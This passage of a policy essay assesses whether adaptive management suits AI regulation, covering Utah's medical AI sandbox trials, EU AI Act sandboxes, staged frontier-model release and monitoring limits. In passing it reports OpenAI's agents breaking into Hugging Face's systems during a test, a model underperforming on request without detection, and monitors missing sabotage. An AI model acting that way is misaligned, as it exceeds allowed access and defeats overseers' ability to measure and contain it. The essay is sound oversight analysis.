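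The trigger responds to sudden events, but an AI can also get worse gradually. Suppose it writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten of them are bad. A 10 per cent sample has a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten, but on average it will include only one, which a reviewer could easily attribute to chance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a review of every clinical disagreement found, but its public description gives no agreement rate that would bring back full review in the third stage. Officials could still intervene, as they could at Glen Canyon Dam. They could make the rule firmer by combining several months of samples and setting in advance the rate that would send the trial back a stage.

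A change to the software should probably have the same effect. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned that once a system has been accepted, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without facing the same scrutiny again. If a company replaced its model after the first stage, the earlier results would describe a product that patients were no longer using.

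### What Utah has changed so far

Doctronic's trial has run longer, so it gives a better idea of how the state uses what it learns. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a physician. Physicians thought 31 per cent of those referrals were unnecessary, or roughly 9 per cent of all requests. The state welcomed the caution. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits, because most of those measurements were scheduled for later phases.

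That order makes sense for safety, but the state could spend most of a year on a trial before learning whether patients find it easier to get their medicine. The state would also need to know what happens to similar patients who renew their prescriptions in the usual way. Doctors make mistakes and clinics have delays, so an AI's error rate is hard to judge without that comparison.

Officials have already revised the trial. Originally, Doctronic could move to the second phase after filling 250 prescriptions in total. Now it must fill 250 in each group of medicines before that group can advance. If there were five equally common groups, the old rule would have required only about 50 prescriptions in each. Finding no errors in 50 prescriptions is consistent with an error rate of almost 6 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for 250. The state also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list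 of drugs and brought in outsiders to check the reported data.

Utah made another change after a dispute. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system was live, and recommended that the state suspend the trial immediately. The board argued that each refill requires a clinical decision, and accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), noting that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed. The department refused to suspend the trial because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and it denied having any interest in a company's profits. But it offered the board a larger role, and a board working group now sees medical proposals before the state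 approves them. The board still only advises, but the state has changed how it makes these decisions as well as the terms of one trial.

The trials have had less visible influence on permanent rules. The office supported a 2025 law on mental health chatbots, and one of its early agreements was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The office does not explain which results from that trial, if any, shaped the law.

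The State of Utah slides list four "long-term regulatory hypotheses" for medical AI. The state could treat AI as an assistant working under a physician, license it much like a doctor, require evidence from clinical trials, or monitor each system throughout its life. Few AI regulators have written down rival rules this plainly. But the slides do not state what each hypothesis predicts, and trials that all use much the same staged review cannot show which is best. Utah has about 40 new proposals waiting, so it could run similar products under different rules and compare the results.

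The state could waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state sandbox cannot waive federal law, and that the Nolla trial leaves open whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

### National sandboxes under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires every EU country to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other countries. The Digital Omnibus extended the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. Spain started early, choosing twelve high-risk systems for a trial in 2025, and used the experience to write guides for other firms.

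European sandboxes relax the rules less than Utah's do. A firm develops and tests its system under an authority's guidance, and the system must still comply with the EU AI Act once it is on the market. If the firm follows the agreed plan and the guidance in good faith, the authorities will not fine it for infringements during the trial, but it remains liable for any damage it causes. Afterwards the authority writes an exit report, which the firm can use to help show that it complies.

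National authorities must also report every year on what they have learned, including whether the Act needs revision. These reports take trial results directly to the people who can change the rules, but the new dates leave little time to use those results. If a government opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will take effect four months later.

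### Favoured firms and friendly regulators

A firm in a sandbox can sell something that its competitors cannot legally offer. Each Utah agreement, for example, covers only one named company. The British figures suggest that admission itself also helps firms raise money, with a start-up that would otherwise have raised £2 million raising £300,000 more. Utah says that admission is not an endorsement, but if part of the benefit comes from reassuring investors, a disclaimer will not stop them from treating it as one.

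Sandboxes also bring regulators close to the firms they supervise. Officials who helped design a trial and announced it to the press will be embarrassed if it fails. Utah's office has a duty to foster innovation as well as protect the public, and it agreed with Doctronic to change the data the company had to collect. The state sensibly wanted to put safety measurements first, but a supervised firm should not have much influence over the indicators used to monitor it.

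Defenders can reply that a regulator will write bad rules for products it has never seen working, and that it must deal closely with firms to learn about their products. Utah limits the favouritism by publishing its agreements and admitting several companies that renew prescriptions. Its advisory group includes Mello, one of the Doctronic trial's best-known critics, as well as a partner in a venture capital firm. The state also tightened Doctronic's conditions after the trial began, which would be surprising if the company had captured the office.

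The reply is convincing as long as trials end and lead to a rule for everyone. With two extensions, a company could keep its privilege for three years while competitors waited. Senator Ted Cruz's proposed SANDBOX Act would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. By then, a firm would have built its business around the exemption, and officials would find it very hard to take away.

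### Harms that spread beyond the trial

Utah's safeguards work mainly by limiting who can be hurt. The first patients are few, they have consented, and a physician can stop the treatment. But a frontier model could do its worst damage to people who never joined a trial. If a regulator let 100 customers test a model very good at hacking, one of them could use it to shut down a hospital. Capping the number of customers limits how many people could misuse the model, but not how many they could harm. Even a test with no customers may not stay contained, as Hugging Face found when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

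The arithmetic is also much less favourable. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one use in a million leads to serious harm, a developer would need about 3 million independent uses with no cases. At that rate, a service with 100 million uses a day could still cause 100 serious harms a day. Even one catastrophe would be too many, so the trial could not safely collect this kind of evidence about catastrophic risks.

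A general-purpose model also has no fixed set of tasks to test. Utah can judge whether Nolla's AI chooses the right acne cream, but it would not learn from good results whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. Releasing a model to vetted users first, as the federal government did with Mythos 5 in June, temporarily limits the danger and can show whether those users find it helpful. But it cannot show what criminals would do with the model, because vetting is meant to exclude them.

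Sandboxes are better suited to products built on general models for a particular job, where a regulator can define a mistake and reverse most of the damage. Similarly, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is less willing to allow trials of medical AI when a wrong answer could cause harm that is more serious or harder to undo.

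## Whether frontier AI meets the conditions for adaptive management

Johnson and Pine present the conditions for adaptive management as seven screening questions, drawn from the US Interior Department's technical guide *Adaptive Management*, by Williams, Szaro and Shapiro (2009). If the answer to any question is no, they advise considering another method. They want agencies to answer the questions in writing, with a senior manager's approval, before calling a programme adaptive. They expect this to eliminate most programmes that are adaptive only in name.

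Whether frontier AI meets the conditions depends on which decision is being made. The table compares decisions about safeguards against misuse of a released model, such as classifiers and identity checks, with the decision to train or release a much stronger model.

| Question | Safeguards on a model the developer hosts | Training or releasing a much stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the decision-maker have legal authority? | Yes for developers, partly for governments | Developers have it only over their own models |
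| Does the decision recur? | Yes | Partly, because each model is different |
| Can people with different values agree on measurable objectives? | Mostly | Not at present |
| Is there a finite set of options? | Yes | Yes |
| Can scientists build plausible models of the response? | Yes for attacks, less so for harm | For some abilities, but not for catastrophic risk |
| Can monitoring guide decisions and test predictions? | Partly | Partly, but not for rare disasters |
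| Can later decisions change? | Yes | Yes, until outsiders have the weights |

### Safeguards on a released model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can decide who may use it and what its classifiers block. Governments have less control, and their powers vary from country to country. Developers must revisit these decisions constantly because attackers keep finding new methods. Their options are limited to making classifiers stricter, checking users' identities, restricting some functions or withdrawing the model.

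People's values conflict, but they can probably compromise. Almost nobody wants a model to help build a biological weapon, but biologists and security researchers object when safeguards block legitimate work. A developer could aim to let through as few attacks as possible while refusing no more than 1 per cent of legitimate requests. That would narrow the argument to what the percentage should be.

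Scientists can also test rival predictions quickly. Suppose a developer does not know whether a stricter classifier will stop attackers or merely make them reword their requests. If it stops them, the share of test attacks that succeed should halve, from 8.5 to 4.25 per cent, but if they just reword, the share should stay about the same. With 1,000 independent attempts against each version, testers would have about a 97 per cent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Fisheries scientists need several similar lakes for a comparison like this, but a developer can run as many copies of a model as it can afford.

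Monitoring is the condition that frontier AI meets least well. A developer can count the attacks it catches, but people who get past the safeguards have strong reason to hide it, and any harm may happen months later and somewhere else. The developer can therefore learn how well its safeguards stop testers without learning how much harm they prevent. Williams and colleagues warn that imprecise monitoring can both slow learning and produce misleading evidence for a bad policy.

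Most of these answers change if the developer publishes the weights. Other people can then run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor what they do or correct a mistake.

### Training or releasing a much stronger model

A company can decide whether to train its own next model, but nobody has authority over every developer. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem for an agency that manages a small area of land surrounded by private property, where its neighbours' decisions may matter more than its own.

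Developers make this decision every few months, but each time about a different model. The Interior guide treats the removal of a large dam as a one-off decision, but notes that managers can use what they learn from one dam when they consider others in the same watershed. Developers can learn from one model to the next in the same way if the models are similar, which is least safe to assume when the new model is much stronger.

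A developer has a finite set of options. It can delay, train a smaller model, keep the new one for internal use, give vetted customers access, offer it to everyone through its own servers or publish the weights. But people disagree about how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable in return for scientific progress or profit, and about who may accept that risk for everyone else. As with the wolves in Montana and Idaho, monitoring cannot settle a dispute about values. Johnson and Pine suggest handling such disputes with techniques such as multi-criteria decision analysis, in which people state how much weight they give to each objective. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unsolved the question of which methods can handle these trade-offs when many effects are hard to quantify.

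Predicting catastrophe is harder still. Imagine two groups of experts, one of which thinks each new generation of models has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, while the other thinks the chance is 10 per cent. A regulator considers them equally credible. After five generations without a disaster, Bayes' theorem gives the more worried group a probability of

0.9⁵ / (0.9⁵ + 0.99⁵) ≈ 0.38

After taking the risk five times, the regulator has reduced its confidence in the more pessimistic estimate only from 50 to 38 per cent. A disaster would settle the argument faster than any other observation.

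Johnson and Pine rule out adaptive management where uncertainty is "deep", meaning that people do not know what they do not know. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* more precisely defines uncertainty as deep when experts or interested parties do not know or cannot agree on how a system works, on the probabilities, or on how to value the outcomes. Decisions about much stronger models arguably qualify on all three counts.

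Williams and colleagues write that adaptive management is most valuable when data are sparse, because it makes people's assumptions explicit and tests them. They are answering the common complaint that sparse data make it unworkable. This is a good reply when an experiment can safely produce the missing data. Testers can find out whether a new model can break into a protected network, or whether a monitor catches attempted sabotage, but they cannot safely test whether a civilisation would survive the model's release. The decision as a whole therefore fails the screening, although several of the smaller decisions within it could pass.

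### Which mistakes can be undone

New Zealand's courts have considered when managers may learn by doing and when they should wait. A company wanted to farm salmon in the Marlborough Sounds, where nitrogen from the farms might have damaged the whole ecosystem. The Supreme Court of New Zealand (2014) held that the choice between adaptive management and prohibition depends on how grave the harm could be, how important the activity is, how uncertain the effects are, and how far adaptive management would reduce the risk and uncertainty. On the last point it looked for four things:

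- good information about conditions before the activity starts
- effective monitoring, using appropriate indicators
- thresholds that trigger action before the damage becomes too great
- a way to remedy the effects before they become irreversible

The judges found that the officials who approved the farms could reasonably conclude that the plan met these conditions. One farm could start with 3,000 tonnes of feed a year and increase it by up to 1,000 tonnes at a time, to a maximum of 6,000. It could expand only if water quality remained good, and it would have to cut feed or remove fish if the water deteriorated. The court added that even a small remaining risk of wiping out an endangered species might rule out adaptive management, whereas a larger risk of less serious harm might not.

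Developers can stage an AI release in much the same way, admitting more users or unlocking more functions as results come in. This is a strong reply to the objection about irreversible harm when the harm grows with use and gives early signs, but a much weaker one when a single early user could cause a catastrophe.

Publishing weights fails the court's last condition because nobody can recall every copy. A developer can reduce the problem by taking reversible steps first, such as offering the model through its own servers for a year and studying how people misuse it before deciding whether to publish the weights. But people may later find ways to make the model more capable, so a year without serious misuse does not prove that publication is safe. The developer also has to secure the weights before this trial begins, because if they were stolen it could no longer choose whether to release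 them.

Waiting has risks too. Williams and colleagues advise managers to analyse doing nothing as carefully as their other options. If a model is good at finding security flaws, for example, withholding it from everyone leaves defenders without its help while another developer may be building something similar.

### Many developers and their reactions

One developer's caution does not stop another from publishing a dangerous model. If six developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to publish, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent.

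Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains why developers may not solve this alone. Everyone benefits from extra precautions, but the developer that takes them bears the burden. In experiments modelled on climate change, players can pay into a common fund to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapses when they do not know where the danger threshold lies, even among players who would prefer to cooperate. Uncertainty about AI thresholds may have the same effect.

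Because there are several frontier AI developers, researchers can learn by comparing their safeguards, for example if one requires identity checks and another relies on classifiers. The companies would have to share data on attacks and use common definitions. Because their models and customers also differ, a regulator would get better evidence by also asking each company to vary its own safeguards.

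Developers may also change their behaviour to get round a rule. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that firms will divide or relabel their systems to stay outside regulatory categories, or pass the risk to customers. Official figures may then improve while the harm moves to places that nobody is monitoring. AI models can also complicate monitoring. When testers told OpenAI's Astra to underperform, it could do so without being detected.

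Regulators can treat evasion as a hypothesis to test. Before they set a training threshold, they could predict that some developers will train several models just below it, decide what evidence would show this, and look for it. Paz suggests simulating how firms might react before a rule takes effect. A simulation depends on its assumptions, but it can reveal an obvious loophole with little effort. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends preparing to cope with harm as well as trying to prevent it. That could mean helping hospitals restore their systems quickly after a cyberattack that a model's safeguards failed to prevent.

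### Warnings that come early enough

Williams and colleagues advise against adaptive management when monitoring cannot keep up with the system. For AI, an early-warning trigger can help, but it has to allow for the time between tests and the time needed to respond. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* a year, tests take place every *m* years and safeguards take *r* years to prepare, the warning level has to be lower than the dangerous level by a factor of

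*g*^(*m* + *r*)

That factor is about 5.2 with ninefold yearly growth, a test every three months and six months of preparation, and 27 if yearly growth is 81-fold. A warning set so low would produce many false alarms. Compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do, as Anthropic found when it gave up its sixfold margin.

The gap shrinks if developers pause at the warning until the safeguards are ready. Preparation time then no longer matters, and the factor falls to 1.7 with ninefold growth and 3 with 81-fold growth. Unlike river managers, who cannot stop the river while they analyse the data, developers can pause training. This is the best reply to the objection that AI changes too fast for adaptive management, although a pause works for the industry only if competitors observe it too.

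Near misses can provide another early warning. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent safeguards fail, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing during a dangerous event. In 1,000 such events, all three would fail once on average and exactly two would fail 27 times, giving investigators 27 near misses to learn from for every disaster. They would have far fewer per disaster if the failures were connected, for instance because the same model did the work and monitored it.

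Regulators also have to avoid crediting a rule with an improvement that would have happened anyway. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, points out that people usually notice a problem when it is at its worst, and that an unusually bad period is often followed by a better one whatever managers do. If officials tighten a rule after a month with many AI incidents, the next month may be quieter even if the change had no effect. Counting near misses continuously and introducing a new safeguard at different times in different places would help regulators tell whether it caused the improvement.

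### Whether an experiment is worth the cost

Lee had tried to use adaptive management as a decision-maker and supported it, but argued that experiments are likely to be slow and costly in many situations. Lee concluded that managers should ask in each case how much the results could improve their decisions. The best example Lee knew of was a declining fishery off north-west Australia. Before starting, the scientist Keith Sainsbury calculated that one set of experiments could quadruple the expected value of the catch. It took about a decade for the experiments to produce strong support for one of four hypotheses and for regulators to change the rules.

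A similar calculation for AI has to include how quickly models go out of date. In an invented example, a model will be useful for one year. Restricting access is worth 6 over the year. Open access is worth 10 if the safeguards hold and −20 if they fail, and the developer thinks they have an 80 per cent chance of holding. Open access is worth 4 on average, so without more information the developer should restrict access.

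A perfect, instant test would raise the expected value to 9.2, because the developer would open access if the safeguards worked and restrict it otherwise. If the test took six months, with access restricted in the meantime, the total would be 3 + 4.6 = 7.6, so the test would still be worth up to 1.6. A test that took the whole year would be worth nothing for this model, though it might help with the next one.

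At 99 per cent confidence in the safeguards, immediate open access would be worth 9.7, and waiting for the six-month test would reduce this to about 8. But if a failure would cause a loss of 2,000 instead of 20, the developer should wait for the test even at 99 per cent confidence. Slow experiments are therefore easiest to justify when a mistake would be very harmful and the test is safe.

Lee also thought managers should not always demand a laboratory standard of proof, because in public policy it is often enough that a conclusion is more likely than not. For AI, that would be a reasonable standard for adding a cheap, reversible safeguard, but much too weak for removing one that protects against catastrophe.

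Opposing parties should also agree on the questions before anyone runs the experiment. Lee suspected that many programmes had failed because planners skipped this step, which gave people who feared the answer a reason to obstruct the research. Developers and their critics may never agree on how fast AI should advance, but they could agree to measure, for example, how often monitors miss sabotage, and state beforehand what each side would conclude from a high or low figure.

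### Precautionary limits

When an experiment is too dangerous, regulators can set a limit and require anyone who wants to exceed it to show first that doing so is safe. Kolt and colleagues favour early action against fast-spreading harm, and compare this approach to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least. Critics object that such limits can deprive society of a new technology's benefits. A Canadian court, which the Supreme Court of New Zealand quoted, saw adaptive management as a way to counter the "potentially paralysing effects" of precaution.

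A limit can work alongside adaptive rules if the limit covers the irreversible step and the adaptive rules cover everything before it. For example, a regulator might ban developers from publishing the weights of models with certain dangerous abilities, while adjusting the rules for hosted access every few months. It would relax the ban only through a slower procedure, after developers had produced evidence that the regulator had specified in advance.

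Developers must be able to gather that evidence without crossing the limit, or the ban will become permanent by default. Closing the duck season would likewise have taught managers little about the effect of hunting. Developers could gather the evidence by testing safeguards on weaker models, or by giving testers a model's weights in a secure facility and showing that the model was still hard to misuse.

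### Testing a policy against many futures

Robust decision-making is a way to choose a policy without first agreeing on a forecast. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts test each policy against hundreds or thousands of possible futures to find the conditions in which it fails. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly argues that governments should not rely on a single forecast of AI progress up to 2030.

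This small invented example uses three futures. *Regret* is the difference between what a policy achieves and what the best policy for that future would have achieved:

| Policy | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail gradually | Safeguards fail suddenly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release widely | 10 | −5 | −20 | 22 |
| Release in stages | 8 | 4 | −4 | 6 |
| Hold back | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

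Staged release has the smallest maximum regret, although it is the best policy in only one of the three futures. If a sudden failure under staged release caused a loss of 40 instead of 4, its maximum regret would rise to 42, and holding back would be the safer choice. The choice therefore depends heavily on how much damage a sudden failure could do before anyone stopped it.

An adaptive regulator could mainly monitor that, and decide beforehand which finding would make it hold back. A LessWrong post, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, proposes combining robust decision-making with a planning method that builds in later adjustments. The analysis can still mislead if it leaves out an important future or values the outcomes badly, so regulators should use new evidence to revise the list of futures as well as the choice of policy.

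Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to national strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible.

### Rehearsing disasters

In *scenario planning*, people work out what they would do in a particular future without estimating how likely it is. For *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, while governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. The exercises identified decisions officials would face and capabilities they lacked, which nobody would want to discover through a real trial.

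A rehearsal can supply the written plan that adaptive management needs, although it cannot show whether a response would work. Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would record the conditions under which they would act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The organisation running the registry would look for gaps and incompatible plans. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own conditions were met. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios and better plans.

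Legislators could give some of these plans legal force. An article in JOLT Digest, published by Harvard's journal of law and technology, proposes passing laws now that would take effect automatically if AI had certain effects on society. This would avoid a long debate during a crisis, but legislators would need indicators harder to manipulate than perplexity.

Mengesha expects companies to resist such commitments, because a published trigger reduces their freedom to respond to competitors and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators. False alarms can also damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it. Regular drills would let regulators correct a badly chosen trigger before they had to rely on it.
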